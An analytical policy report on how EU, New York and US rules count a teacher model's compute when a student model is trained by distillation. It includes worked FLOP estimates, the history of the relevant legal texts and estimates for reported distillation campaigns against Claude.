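The annex does not mention grading, but the general rule probably covers it. The exclusion for reward models applies to training them, not running them, and grading candidate data isn't "purely diagnostic", because the developer uses the grades to choose what the student learns from. Counting the grading would bring the example model to 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The grader's training would still be left out. If the example grader, which has 70 billion parameters, had trained on 15 trillion tokens, its training would have taken 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than the student's own training.

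### Data the developer publishes

The Commission exempts publicly accessible synthetic data because it "may be indistinguishable from other publicly accessible data". This is a good reason to exempt text that a developer finds on the web, since the developer may not know that a model wrote it. The reason is poor for text that the developer generated itself and then released, but the exemption covers that too, because the annex doesn't specify who must have published the data, or when.

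If the example developer put its 2.5 trillion synthetic tokens online, its total would fall from 1.16 × 10^25 to 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, although the student would be the same. At about four bytes per token, the files would take up 10,000 gigabytes, which is cheap to host. The main drawback for the developer would be that competitors could train on the data too.

The result is less certain if the developer publishes only the tokens it kept. The paragraph on discarded data applies to models trained on data that is not public, so the discarded tokens are probably excluded from the total, as the published ones are. If they still counted under the general rule, the total would be 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP without grading and 1.1 × 10^25 with it. The developer could remove this doubt by publishing the discarded tokens too.

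Recital 111 gives grounds to challenge this exemption. It covers synthetic data generation intended to improve the model and does not distinguish public from private data. A developer that generates text for its own student has that intent, even if it later publishes the text, whereas a stranger who posts synthetic text online does not intend to improve the example student. A court could therefore decide that the exemption is too wide. Casper and colleagues propose a narrower exemption for open resources in general, under which regulators could still count anything the developer had released recently, for example in the six months before the model's development began.

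### The teacher's passes for soft labels

The Commission does not say explicitly whether forward passes count when the teacher supplies probabilities instead of text. Paragraph 120 covers "synthetic data" and "samples", which most naturally mean finished text. A developer could argue that the annex's only item about distillation is an exclusion.

The case for counting these passes is stronger. The exclusion covers compute "used to train parent model(s)", and running a finished teacher over the student's text doesn't train the teacher. The passes also contribute to the student's capabilities, so they count under the general rule unless an exclusion applies. It would be odd to count the teacher's passes when it generates text but not when it gives probabilities for existing text, especially as the student usually learns more from the probabilities. On this reading, the soft-label version of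 the example model comes to 1.96 × 10^25 FLOP.

If stored probabilities are a form of synthetic data, the exemption for public data could apply here too, and publishing them would reduce that total to 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick is harder to classify, because many of the forward passes that produced its labels also helped train its teacher, Behemoth. The Commission excludes computation used to train a parent model but probably counts computation used to produce labels, and the annex has no rule for computation that does both. Counting Behemoth's passes over all of Maverick's text would put Maverick over the EU threshold.

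### When a student does inherit its teacher's compute

Some legal summaries of the guidelines suggest that a distilled model inherits the compute of its parent model. For a student trained from scratch, this contradicts the annex, which excludes the compute used to train parent models. However, the claim can be true in two situations.

A student may start with some of its teacher's parameters. DistilBERT, for example, started with every second layer of BERT before the full model was distilled into it. Under paragraph 121, a developer that starts from existing parameters must count the compute used to train them. If the example student began this way, its total would rise from 1.3 × 10^25 to 4.9 × 10^25 FLOP. The exclusion for parent models would support leaving that compute out, since the same model is both the teacher and the source of the parameters. Counting it seems the better reading,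 because the teacher's training directly shaped parameters that are now in the student.

A student may also legally be the same model as its teacher. The Commission names distillation among the techniques that make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins. It therefore treats everything a developer does after a large pre-training run as further development of the same model. A developer that shrinks a finished teacher and uses a short round of distillation to restore its performance has probably not made a new model, so the teacher's classification would carry over. The example student had its own large pre-training run, on 20 trillion tokens, so it is a new model.

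This broad idea of a model may explain a puzzling phrase in the annex. The Commission excludes the training of a parent model "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model". Read literally, the phrase would let a developer that trained a model on the model's own outputs ignore its pre-training, which the Commission can't have intended. The phrase makes more sense for a case like DeepSeek's R1-Zero. DeepSeek built R1-Zero and R1 on the same pre-trained base, so the Commission would regard them as one model, but R1-Zero influenced R1 only through the text it generated. DeepSeek would then count the compute used to pre-train the base model and generate that text, but not the compute used for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning.

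### Two definitions and a 30% margin

The Commission uses the broad count only for models with systemic risk and for deciding whether a model is one of them. For all other models, training compute means only the compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. The Commission treats 10^23 FLOP by this narrower count as a sign that a model is general-purpose.

Suppose a student with one billion parameters trains on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10^22 FLOP. If the example teacher wrote 200 billion of those tokens and the developer kept them all, generation took another 1.6 × 10^23. The broad count is 2.2 × 10^23, but the compute criterion for a general-purpose model uses the narrow count, which is 6 × 10^22, so the model doesn't meet it. The Commission doesn't explain why it uses two definitions. The most likely reason is that it wants simple criteria for the many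 developers who have to check whether the rules apply to them. A small developer still has to be sure that its broad count is below 10^25, but a rough upper bound is usually enough for that.

Developers may use any estimation method as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure, and they must document their assumptions and uncertainties. A report of 10^25 FLOP is therefore compatible with a true total of up to 1.3 × 10^25, which is the example model's total with grading. Without grading, the model's total is 1.16 × 10^25, which is within the margin of any report from about 8.9 × 10^24 to 1.66 × 10^25. However, the margin only allows for uncertainty in a developer's best estimate, so a developer that logged 1.16 × 10^25 can't subtract 23% to report a figure below the threshold.

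The margin also limits which records are precise enough. An estimate can be within 30% of every total in a range only if the highest total is no more than about 1.86 times the lowest (1.3 ÷ 0.7). When the example developer had only chip-hours and assumed 5 to 20% utilisation, its total could be anywhere from 7.2 × 10^24 to 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, a factor of 2.5, which is too wide. It would have to measure utilisation or count tokens to meet the standard.

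Developers must estimate the total before the large pre-training run starts, then monitor it throughout the model's life. Synthetic data makes the first estimate harder because the developer may not know how much of the generated text it will keep. If the example developer expected to keep 40% of the teacher's text, it would plan to generate 6.25 trillion tokens and estimate a total of 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP. It actually keeps 25%, so it needs to generate 10 trillion tokens and passes the threshold. It must then notify the Commission, even if training is unfinished, giving the total to two significant figures and explaining how it made the estimate.

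### How the rule changed between the draft and the final text

The Commission's draft guidelines, published in April 2025 in the EU AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, do not mention distillation or teachers. Casper and colleagues nevertheless describe the draft as supporting counting teacher models used for distillation. If that description were right, the Commission would have reversed its position within a few months.

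The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, proposed to count activities that were part of training or were "directly feeding into the training of the model", such as synthetic data generation. Casper and colleagues may have thought that training a teacher also feeds into training the student. However, the AI Office also proposed to exclude work done before the large pre-training run, such as research and small test runs. A teacher finished before the student's run began would seem to fall under that exclusion. The AI Office worded the exclusion loosely, because if applied strictly it would also cover most synthetic data, which the AI Office meant to count. The proposal would also have counted the training of models that a developer combined into a new one, but a teacher is combined with its student only if the student takes over its parameters.

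The final text therefore seems to settle a question that the draft left open. The table compares the two versions.

| Question | April 2025 draft | July 2025 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data | Counts | Counts unless the data is publicly accessible |
| Synthetic data from someone else | Counts; reasonable estimates allowed | No separate rule |
| Discarded samples | Mentioned only as a difficulty in estimating | Count |
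| Training the teacher | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Training reward models | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Allowed error | Approximations that change the result by less than 5% | 30% overall |
| A developer's own changes to its model | A distinct model if they take more than about 3 × 10^24 FLOP and significantly change systemic risk | The same model |

The Commission gave reasons for exempting public data and for counting discarded samples, but none for excluding the teacher's training. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions, doesn't report a reason either. The Commission took advice from a group of experts set up by its Joint Research Centre, and the centre's study also recommended leaving out the training of models that generate data. It is unclear how much this influenced the Commission.

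The exclusion is easy to defend on practical grounds because it avoids dividing a teacher's compute among its students. The law may also apply directly to a large teacher. The example teacher's training took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the threshold. Recital 97 generally exempts a model that its developer uses only for internal processes, if these aren't essential to a product or service for others and people's rights aren't affected. But under the same recital, models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". If that covers teachers the developer never releases, leaving their training out of the student's total matters less, because the Commission could supervise those teachers directly, though it would still learn little about what a particular student had gained from them.

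Recital 111 gives some support for counting a teacher's training when the developer trained the teacher solely to produce one student, because that training was intended to improve the student. A teacher built for a chatbot had another purpose. The Commission excludes the training of both kinds of teacher, which is simpler because the Commission doesn't have to work out why a developer trained the teacher.

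### Microsoft's objection to tracking synthetic data

The submission *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* asked the EU to drop the requirement to track compute used for synthetic data. Microsoft's German subsidiary sent it to Germany's economy ministry on 23 June 2025, according to the German parliament's lobby register (Lobbyregister, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz*, 2025). That was a month after the public consultation closed and a week before the Commission presented a version of the guidelines to EU governments.

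Microsoft argued that the compute used to generate synthetic data has no direct connection to the data in the final training mix. It wrote that developers are unlikely to use an entire generated dataset, and that isolating the compute for the part they use is "technically infeasible".

The Commission doesn't appear to have replied to Microsoft by name, but its rule on discarded samples addresses much of Microsoft's argument. If all 100 samples count, the developer needs only the total compute for the whole dataset and doesn't have to work out how much went into the 10 it used.

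Microsoft's claim that the compute can't be isolated also seems too strong. A developer that logs the tokens its teacher reads and writes for each document can estimate the compute for any part of a dataset. The objection is stronger when the developer leaves data out for reasons unrelated to quality. A company might generate a trillion tokens for general use and train a student on only the 100 billion that concern medicine. This student doesn't use the other 900 billion, and the developer didn't need to generate them to get the medical text. The Commission's reasoning would suggest not counting the compute used to generate them, although the annex doesn't address this case.

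The burden is also smaller than the objection implies for models far below the threshold. Microsoft's phi-4 used a lot of synthetic data, but Epoch AI estimates that its training and data generation together took only about 10^24 FLOP. Even if generation had taken ten times the estimated compute, the total would be about 3 × 10^24. The developer of such a model can show that it is below 10^25 without detailed records.

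In the same submission, Microsoft asked for the threshold to rise to 10^26 FLOP, preferably before the rules took effect in August 2025. It also wanted developers to have the option of a test based on capabilities instead of compute. The Commission kept the threshold at 10^25. A developer that contests its model's classification can use benchmark results as evidence but bears the burden of proof.

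### Possible revisions in 2026

The Act requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when technological developments make this necessary. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (February 2026) summarised an internal Commission note that listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk. Bertuzzi reported that by April the Commission had still not committed to a change.

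At the start of May, the Commission's web page for the guidelines had only the July 2025 version. The Commission's power to fine developers took effect on 2 August 2026.

If the threshold were raised to 10^26 FLOP, the example model would fall below it under every reading of the annex discussed here, including the one that counts the teacher's training. The uncertainties about public data and soft labels would then matter only for much larger projects. For example, a developer whose own training took 5 × 10^25 FLOP would cross the new threshold if its teacher used slightly more than that to generate private data, but could stay below it by publishing the data.

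## Rules that reach back to the teacher

The European Commission leaves the teacher's training compute out of a student's total, and so do the narrower rules. Lawmakers can include it by adding the teacher's compute to the student's, as Casper and colleagues propose. They can instead cover any student whose teacher passed a threshold, however little compute the student used. New York enacted such a clause in December 2025 and dropped it three months later.

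### Counting everything upstream

Casper and colleagues would count all the compute and money a developer spends upstream of the final system, including work outside the student's own training run, such as curating data and training a teacher. They would also count arithmetic that is unnecessary in theory, such as multiplying by the zeros that some training methods introduce. Unlike the Frontier Model Forum, they would include recalculated intermediate results and abandoned versions of a model. They argue that developers can use any exclusion to shrink their reported totals. They are most concerned about what they call the "distillation loophole", in which a developer trains a student on a teacher's outputs and reports only the student's compute.

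They do not discuss dividing a teacher's compute among several students. They also seem to count the teacher's training even if the developer had other uses for the teacher, since they would add R1's training to V3's total although DeepSeek also released R1 as a product. If the example developer trained the teacher itself, the student's total is therefore 4.9 × 10^25 FLOP, assuming the grader is another company's open model. If the developer had also trained the grader, on 15 trillion tokens, the total would be 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

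### The exemption for open resources

A developer could leave out the compute used to create existing resources that anyone can get for free. Casper and colleagues give two reasons. Records of how such resources were made are often inconsistent, and the resources provide a "zero-effort capability floor", meaning that everyone already has access to the capabilities they make possible. The developer would still count the compute it uses to work with them.

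| Where the example student's data comes from | What counts | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| A teacher the developer trained | Own training, generation, grading and the teacher's training | 4.9 × 10^25 |
| Another party's open teacher, which the developer runs | Own training, generation and grading | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| Another party's free dataset, already graded | Own training | 3.6 × 10^24 |

The exemption creates a loophole, because a developer could publish a half-finished component, such as a base model, and then claim the exemption for it. Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators may want to count anything the developer released recently, for example in the six months before it began developing the new model. They define a developer to include companies that formally work together, so partners could not avoid the rule by passing an open model between them.

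Six months may be too short. If the example developer published its teacher seven months before starting on the student, its total would fall from 4.9 × 10^25 to 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Having to let competitors use the teacher would deter a company that sells access to its best models, but not one that publishes its models anyway, as DeepSeek does.

The exemption can also give identical students very different totals. For R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, DeepSeek would leave out the pre-training of Alibaba's open base model and count R1's training, for a total of about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Another company that made an identical student after DeepSeek published R1 would count neither, so its total would be at most a few times 10^21 FLOP, for generating the answers and fine-tuning on them. The EU counts the base model's training and leaves out the teacher's for both companies.

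The gap between the two companies makes sense if a threshold is meant to identify developers that add to what everyone can already do, because one more student made from R1 and Qwen2.5 adds little once both are public. But a threshold meant to identify capable models should treat the two companies the same, because their students are the same.

### Safety work and separate cost limits

Casper and colleagues would also exempt work that a developer does only to reduce risks to society, as long as it doesn't make the model more capable. Their examples are removing child abuse material from training data, teaching a model to refuse criminal requests, and testing for national security risks. Without this exemption, a developer near a threshold would have a reason to skip such work.

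If 500 billion of the example teacher's tokens were refusals for safety training, the developer could leave out 4 × 10^23 FLOP, about 3% of the total excluding the teacher's training. Grading is harder to classify. A grader that removes both dangerous and badly written text in the same pass also improves the student, so its 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP should probably count. Casper and colleagues expect some companies to present capability work as safety work and would require a justification that an auditor can check.

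They also want separate thresholds for compute and cost, either of which would trigger a law's requirements. Text from a model takes a lot of compute but is much cheaper than text from people, which takes none. If a law used only one measure, a developer could lower its total by switching from one kind of data to the other. A cost threshold also helps when a developer buys a service and can't find out how much compute the seller used, since the developer still has the invoice.

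Setting thresholds for both compute and cost would do little about small, valuable datasets. The 5,000 chip-hours used to produce the fine-tuning data for DeepSeek's students would cost about $10,000 at the $2 an hour that DeepSeek uses in its own estimates. If DeepSeek had instead paid experts $50 for each of the 800,000 examples, the data would have cost $40 million. A cost threshold might cover a developer that paid the experts, but the generated data adds almost nothing to either total. Data like this would change whether a developer crosses a threshold only if the teacher's training also counted.

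### New York's distillation clause

New York's legislature avoided the arithmetic of adding a teacher's compute. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, a model was a "frontier model" if it met either of two tests:

- Its training took more than 10^26 operations, at a compute cost of more than $100 million.
- Its developer produced it by applying "knowledge distillation" to a model that met the first test, at a compute cost of more than $5 million for the student.

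The act defined knowledge distillation as any supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". This definition covers written text as well as soft labels.

The example model would not have counted as a frontier model under the clause, because its teacher took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, about a third of the required 10^26. At 40% utilisation and $2 per H100-hour, that training would have cost about $51 million, which is also too little to qualify. Nor would the clause have covered any of the four distilled models discussed earlier whose teachers' compute can be estimated. Even Meta's Behemoth took only about half of the required compute.

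If the example teacher had trained on 45 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion, it would have met the first test, at 1.08 × 10^26 FLOP and about $150 million. The student's status would then have depended on the hourly price of chips. Its own training would have cost $5.1 million at $2 an hour, just above the minimum, but $4.8 million at $1.90, just below it. The act required developers to use average published US cloud prices at the start of training, which leaves them some choice.

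The clause had other gaps:

- **Cheap fine-tuning.** The cost covered only the "final training run". For a student like R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, that could mean only the fine-tuning, which would cost roughly $1,000 for each pass over 4 billion tokens. The clause would then have missed students that gained a lot from a little data, even if their teacher was a frontier model.
- **Chains of students.** The teacher had to meet the first test itself, so a developer could have put a medium-sized student between the frontier model and the final one.
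- **Small developers.** The act's duties fell only on developers that had spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models. A start-up that spent $10 million distilling another company's model would have made a frontier model but had no duties under the act.

The clause in the bill that the New York State Assembly received in March 2025 covered every model distilled from a frontier model, with no minimum cost for the student. The legislature then added the $5 million minimum. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, according to *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Cooley. The amended act, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, repealed the original text and left out the distillation clause.

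| | Bill, March 2025 | Signed December 2025 | Amended March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student of a frontier model | Covered at any cost | Covered above $5 million | Covered only if its own total passes 10^26 |
| Other models | Over 10^26 and $100 million | Over 10^26 and $100 million | Over 10^26 |
| Who has the main duties | Developers that spent over $100 million in total, and over $5 million on one model | Developers that spent over $100 million in total | Developers of frontier models with revenue over $500 million |

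Cooley notes that most of the changes bring New York's act into line with California's, which is probably why the clause disappeared. The amendment also removed a weakness in the first test. New York had required a model to exceed both a compute threshold and a cost threshold, whereas Casper and colleagues would let either one suffice. At the prices used above, 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million. If chip prices had fallen by 30%, a model that barely exceeded the compute threshold would have cost less than the $100 million threshold, and the act would not have covered it.

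### Comparable wording in other laws

California's act never had a distillation clause, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted in comparing the two states. California's definition and the one in the 2026 amendment to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* both include modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". This wording most naturally covers a teacher's training only if the student starts from the teacher's parameters, since training a separate student doesn't modify the teacher. Under this reading, the example model's total is 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, less than 4% of the 10^26 threshold. Including everything upstream would bring it to only about half the threshold.

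The federal government took a different approach to models built from other models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), an export rule from the last days of the Biden administration, would have required companies to get a licence before sending the parameters of the most advanced closed models abroad. The text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) also covers foreign-produced models that have been trained further or modified, for example by fine-tuning.

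Models built from open ones were generally exempt. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, a developer lost this exemption if its additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the operations used to train the most advanced open model, whichever was higher. If the example developer had started from an open model and used all 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP of the student's training to develop it further, the additional training would have been about a seventh of 2.5 × 10^25 operations.

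These provisions concern what happens to a model's parameters, so they don't apply to a student that learned only from a teacher's text. The rule did quantify the idea of a capability floor by exempting any model that took less compute to train than the most advanced published one. The effective threshold would therefore have risen as developers released larger open models. The bureau later rescinded the rule and had not replaced it when the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent wrote *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule*.

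### Burden, confidentiality and weak students

Casper and colleagues acknowledge that rigorous accounting could burden developers. Accounting for the teacher's own training should usually add little work. A developer whose teacher is as large as the one in the example already has to estimate the teacher's compute to find out whether it exceeds the EU threshold. Most of the burden would come from other upstream work, such as filters, graders and early experiments, whose compute the developer may not have recorded.

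They also warn that giving regulators sensitive information creates security risks. A teacher's compute could reveal a lot about a model the company has never released. Anyone who knew that the example teacher took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP and trained on 15 trillion tokens could work out that it has 400 billion active parameters. A regulator could ask for a single total, but it would then struggle to check the exemptions, which is one reason Casper and colleagues want itemised reports. New York's amended act exempts safety incident reports from public records requests, and a law could protect compute reports in the same way, although this would not protect them from hackers.

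The most serious objection to counting the teacher's compute in full is that the rule then covers weak students, such as the one-billion-parameter phone model mentioned earlier. New York's clause had two safeguards against this. The $5 million minimum would have excluded such a student, which would cost about $170,000 to train on 20 trillion tokens. The requirement for "similar or equivalent capabilities" would also have excluded a student much weaker than its teacher, but only after someone had tested both models, so no one could know in advance whether the clause applied. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) recommends that regulators instead allow for a compute saving of up to about tenfold when they apply thresholds to models that reuse earlier ones.

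It is also unclear how far "upstream" extends. Casper and colleagues give the example of basic research that leads to a technique later used in a model, and accept that some ambiguity is inevitable. Final training runs seem to be a small part of research compute at a company like OpenAI, so a developer's choices about which other research to count could affect its total more than including the teacher does. A regulator could reduce the ambiguity by specifying what counts, such as the training of any model whose outputs the student trained on. This would exclude most research and still close the distillation loophole.

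### Regulating developers instead of models

If a law applied to all of a company's models, nobody would have to decide how much of a teacher model's compute to count toward each student. Epoch AI suggests regulating organisations partly to avoid defining exactly which kinds of compute count. Casper and colleagues likewise say policymakers may want to regulate developers or "model families", since two models built from the same base often behave alike and testing both may be redundant.

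This works best when the developer trains its own teacher. The teacher is usually larger than its students, so it would bring the company under the law. The regulator could then ask about any student that seemed risky. A one-billion-parameter student could get a quick check instead of the full set of tests.

California and New York impose their main duties on companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The safety framework these companies must publish covers only their frontier models, so it excludes a student model below the threshold even if it covers the teacher. Both states also require these companies to assess catastrophic risks from using frontier models internally, which could include using a teacher to generate training data.

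A law that applied to whole companies would still need a way to select them. Adding up all of a company's compute would avoid double counting, but the total would grow with each new model, even if it was no more capable than the others. If the example developer had trained four students like the one in the example, its total would be 8.8 × 10^25 FLOP, counting the teacher once. A fifth would take it past 10^26. Revenue is easier to verify than compute, but a new company can train a powerful model before it earns much.

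Small companies that distill large companies' models are a harder problem. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers under New York's amended act. A company that trains a student on another developer's outputs does more than use the model, but the act still doesn't cover it if its own training stays below the threshold. California's legislature anticipated part of this problem when it found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need another law, according to AGORA's copy of California's act.

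## When the teacher belongs to another organisation

A developer that trains a student on the outputs of another company's model usually has only some of the figures needed to count the teacher's compute. The developer knows roughly how many tokens it obtained, while the teacher's owner knows how large the teacher is and how much compute its training took. Which figures each company has depends on how the developer gets the data.

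| How the student's developer gets the data | Who knows the teacher's size | Who knows the tokens processed | Who knows the teacher's training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays for a service that hides the model's size | The seller | The seller and the buyer | The seller |
| Runs an open-weight teacher itself | Everyone | The student's developer | The owner, and everyone if it publishes enough detail |
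| Downloads a dataset that someone else's model wrote | The teacher's owner, and everyone if the teacher is open | The dataset's creator | The teacher's owner |
| Uses a service against the owner's terms | The owner | The student's developer and the owner, each in part | The owner |

A developer that buys a teacher's outputs can report the number of tokens it was billed for, which normally includes hidden reasoning tokens, but only the seller can convert that number into an exact FLOP count. A developer that runs an open-weight teacher can report the generation compute on its own.

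Only the creator of a public dataset can say how much text was discarded in making it. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, gives an example of such selection. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. Another developer could not tell from the examples alone how many answers the researchers rejected. The missing number hardly matters here, because even if o1 had a trillion active parameters and generated 10,000 tokens in each of 50,000 attempts, it would have used 10^21 FLOP, or 0.01% of the EU threshold.

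A developer that breaks the owner's terms could report its tokens only by admitting the breach. The owner can count suspicious requests but can't see which student trained on the answers. This case differs from an ordinary purchase only in breaching the contract. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's restrict training competing systems without permission. The teacher does the same computation in both cases, so there is no reason to count its compute differently.

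### Estimating a hidden teacher's compute

An outsider can multiply the tokens by a range of plausible sizes:

Generation compute ≈ 2 × (lowest to highest plausible active parameters) × tokens bought

If a developer buys 500 billion tokens, including those the service reads, from a model with between 50 and 500 billion active parameters, generation takes between 5 × 10^22 and 5 × 10^23 FLOP. Even the higher figure is only 5% of the EU threshold, so the purchase matters only to a developer already very close to it.

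The price provides a cross-check, because a seller that covers its costs can't use more computation than the buyer pays for:

Generation compute ≤ amount paid × FLOP per dollar

An H100 that costs $2 an hour and runs at 5 to 20% utilisation delivers about 0.9 to 3.6 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar. If the 500 billion tokens cost $1 million, generation took at most 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, so the model had at most about 360 billion active parameters. At the same rate, a developer would have to spend at least $28 million on generated text for the generation alone to reach 10^25 FLOP.

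This ceiling is rough, because newer chips and 8-bit arithmetic can deliver several times as much computation per dollar, while profit margins often put the true figure far below the ceiling. Sellers usually charge several times more for a token the model writes than for one it reads, although both take the same compute. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debrief 128 Days Later* explains that a provider can also lower its cost per token for the same model by serving more users at once on each chip, which makes every user wait longer.

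Resale prices can be misleading. According to *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, developers in China can reportedly buy Claude tokens for as little as 10% of the usual price. An estimator who used that price would set the ceiling ten times too low.

Not knowing the teacher's size rarely prevents a developer from meeting the European Commission's 30% accuracy standard, because the standard applies to the developer's total compute. If the teacher had between 100 and 400 billion active parameters, the example developer could buy about 7 trillion tokens before the uncertainty in its total exceeded 30%. At that point, the total would be between 5.0 × 10^24 and 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP, including the student's own training but not grading.

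### Anthropic's figures

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude against its terms. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic gave neither token counts nor model sizes. At an assumed 2,000 tokens per exchange and 100 billion active parameters, generation took

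2 × 100 billion × 16 million × 2,000 ≈ 6.4 × 10^21 FLOP

or 0.06% of the EU threshold.

The exchanges were probably longer than that. Most came from MiniMax, which according to Anthropic sought coding and tool use capabilities, where a model may read long files and earlier steps. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the researcher Nathan Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, or 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together. With the same model size, that is 3 to 8 × 10^22 FLOP, still under 1% of the threshold.

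Anthropic later reported much larger numbers. In a 10 June letter to two US senators, it attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to operators affiliated with Alibaba (Euronext, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, 2026). By September it had counted nearly 200 million exchanges in five campaigns and attributed 151 million of them, made between May and July, to Alibaba (Сизов, *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek*, 2026). The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping periods, so adding them could count some exchanges twice.

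| Developer | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | FLOP at 2,000 tokens each | FLOP at 25,000 tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 6 × 10^19 | 7.5 × 10^20 |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | 1.4 × 10^21 | 1.7 × 10^22 |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 5.2 × 10^21 | 6.5 × 10^22 |
| Alibaba | 151 million | 6 × 10^22 | 7.6 × 10^23 |

If each Alibaba exchange used 25,000 tokens, their total compute would be 7.6% of the EU threshold, or 30% if Claude had 400 billion active parameters. That could put a student model over the threshold if its other compute was already close. But the figure is near the top of the plausible range. Much of the input repeats in long coding sessions, so caching would lower the count. Alibaba may also have divided the answers among several students.

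Exchange counts have other weaknesses. Anthropic says resellers mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests, and its counts omit any campaigns it didn't detect. DeepSeek had Claude score answers against marking schemes, so some of the computation was grading rather than generation. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release, so the teacher changed partway through that campaign. Anthropic could remove the largest uncertainty by publishing token counts, which it needs to bill customers.

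For the February campaigns, counting the compute used for generation would barely change the students' totals, and neither would adding an output share of Claude's training compute. Only counting all of that training compute or applying the maximum rule would make a large difference. If training the relevant Claude model took more than 10^25 FLOP, either rule would put every student above the EU threshold, regardless of how many exchanges it used. A hundred exchanges would count for as much as DeepSeek's 150,000 or MiniMax's 13 million.

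### The agencies' advisory and the replies

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made similar accusations in an April memo, describing the distillation as industrial in scale (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). China's embassy called the claim "pure slander" (PC Gamer, *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*).

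In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI's advisory *Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The US agencies say distillation is the core of these companies' strategy. They also say the six extracted "billions of tokens" from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek may have paid little for that data. At $15 per million tokens, ten billion tokens would cost $150,000, or less than 3% of the published figure. The omission is large only if DeepSeek took hundreds of billions of tokens, or if the cost includes developing the teachers.

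The advisory is too imprecise to use for counting the teachers' training compute. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, before most of those models existed, though the agencies may mean later versions of R1 and V3. Two of the 12 models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after the period the agencies give.

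The agencies list 18 teachers for Moonshot, including Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and Nano Banana, which are two names for the same model. Adding up training compute from this list would count some training twice. The list also includes GPT-oss-20b, a small open-weight model that OpenAI released under a permissive licence. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) on adversarial distillation treats distillation from an open model under such a licence as authorised.

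Moonshot has disputed the most specific accusation, that it used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Kratsios made the accusation in July (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*), and the advisory repeats it. Randy Xia, a Moonshot team member, replied that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days would be a Guinness record (华尔街见闻, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). Outside researchers also pointed to a lack of evidence (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*).

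The dates make it very unlikely that Fable contributed much to K3's pre-training. They don't rule out a late round of fine-tuning, since training on a few billion tokens can take less than a day on a large cluster. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Nathan Lambert thinks Fable probably had no impact on K3, because a first set of teacher-written examples is only the start of a long process of filtering and reinforcement learning.

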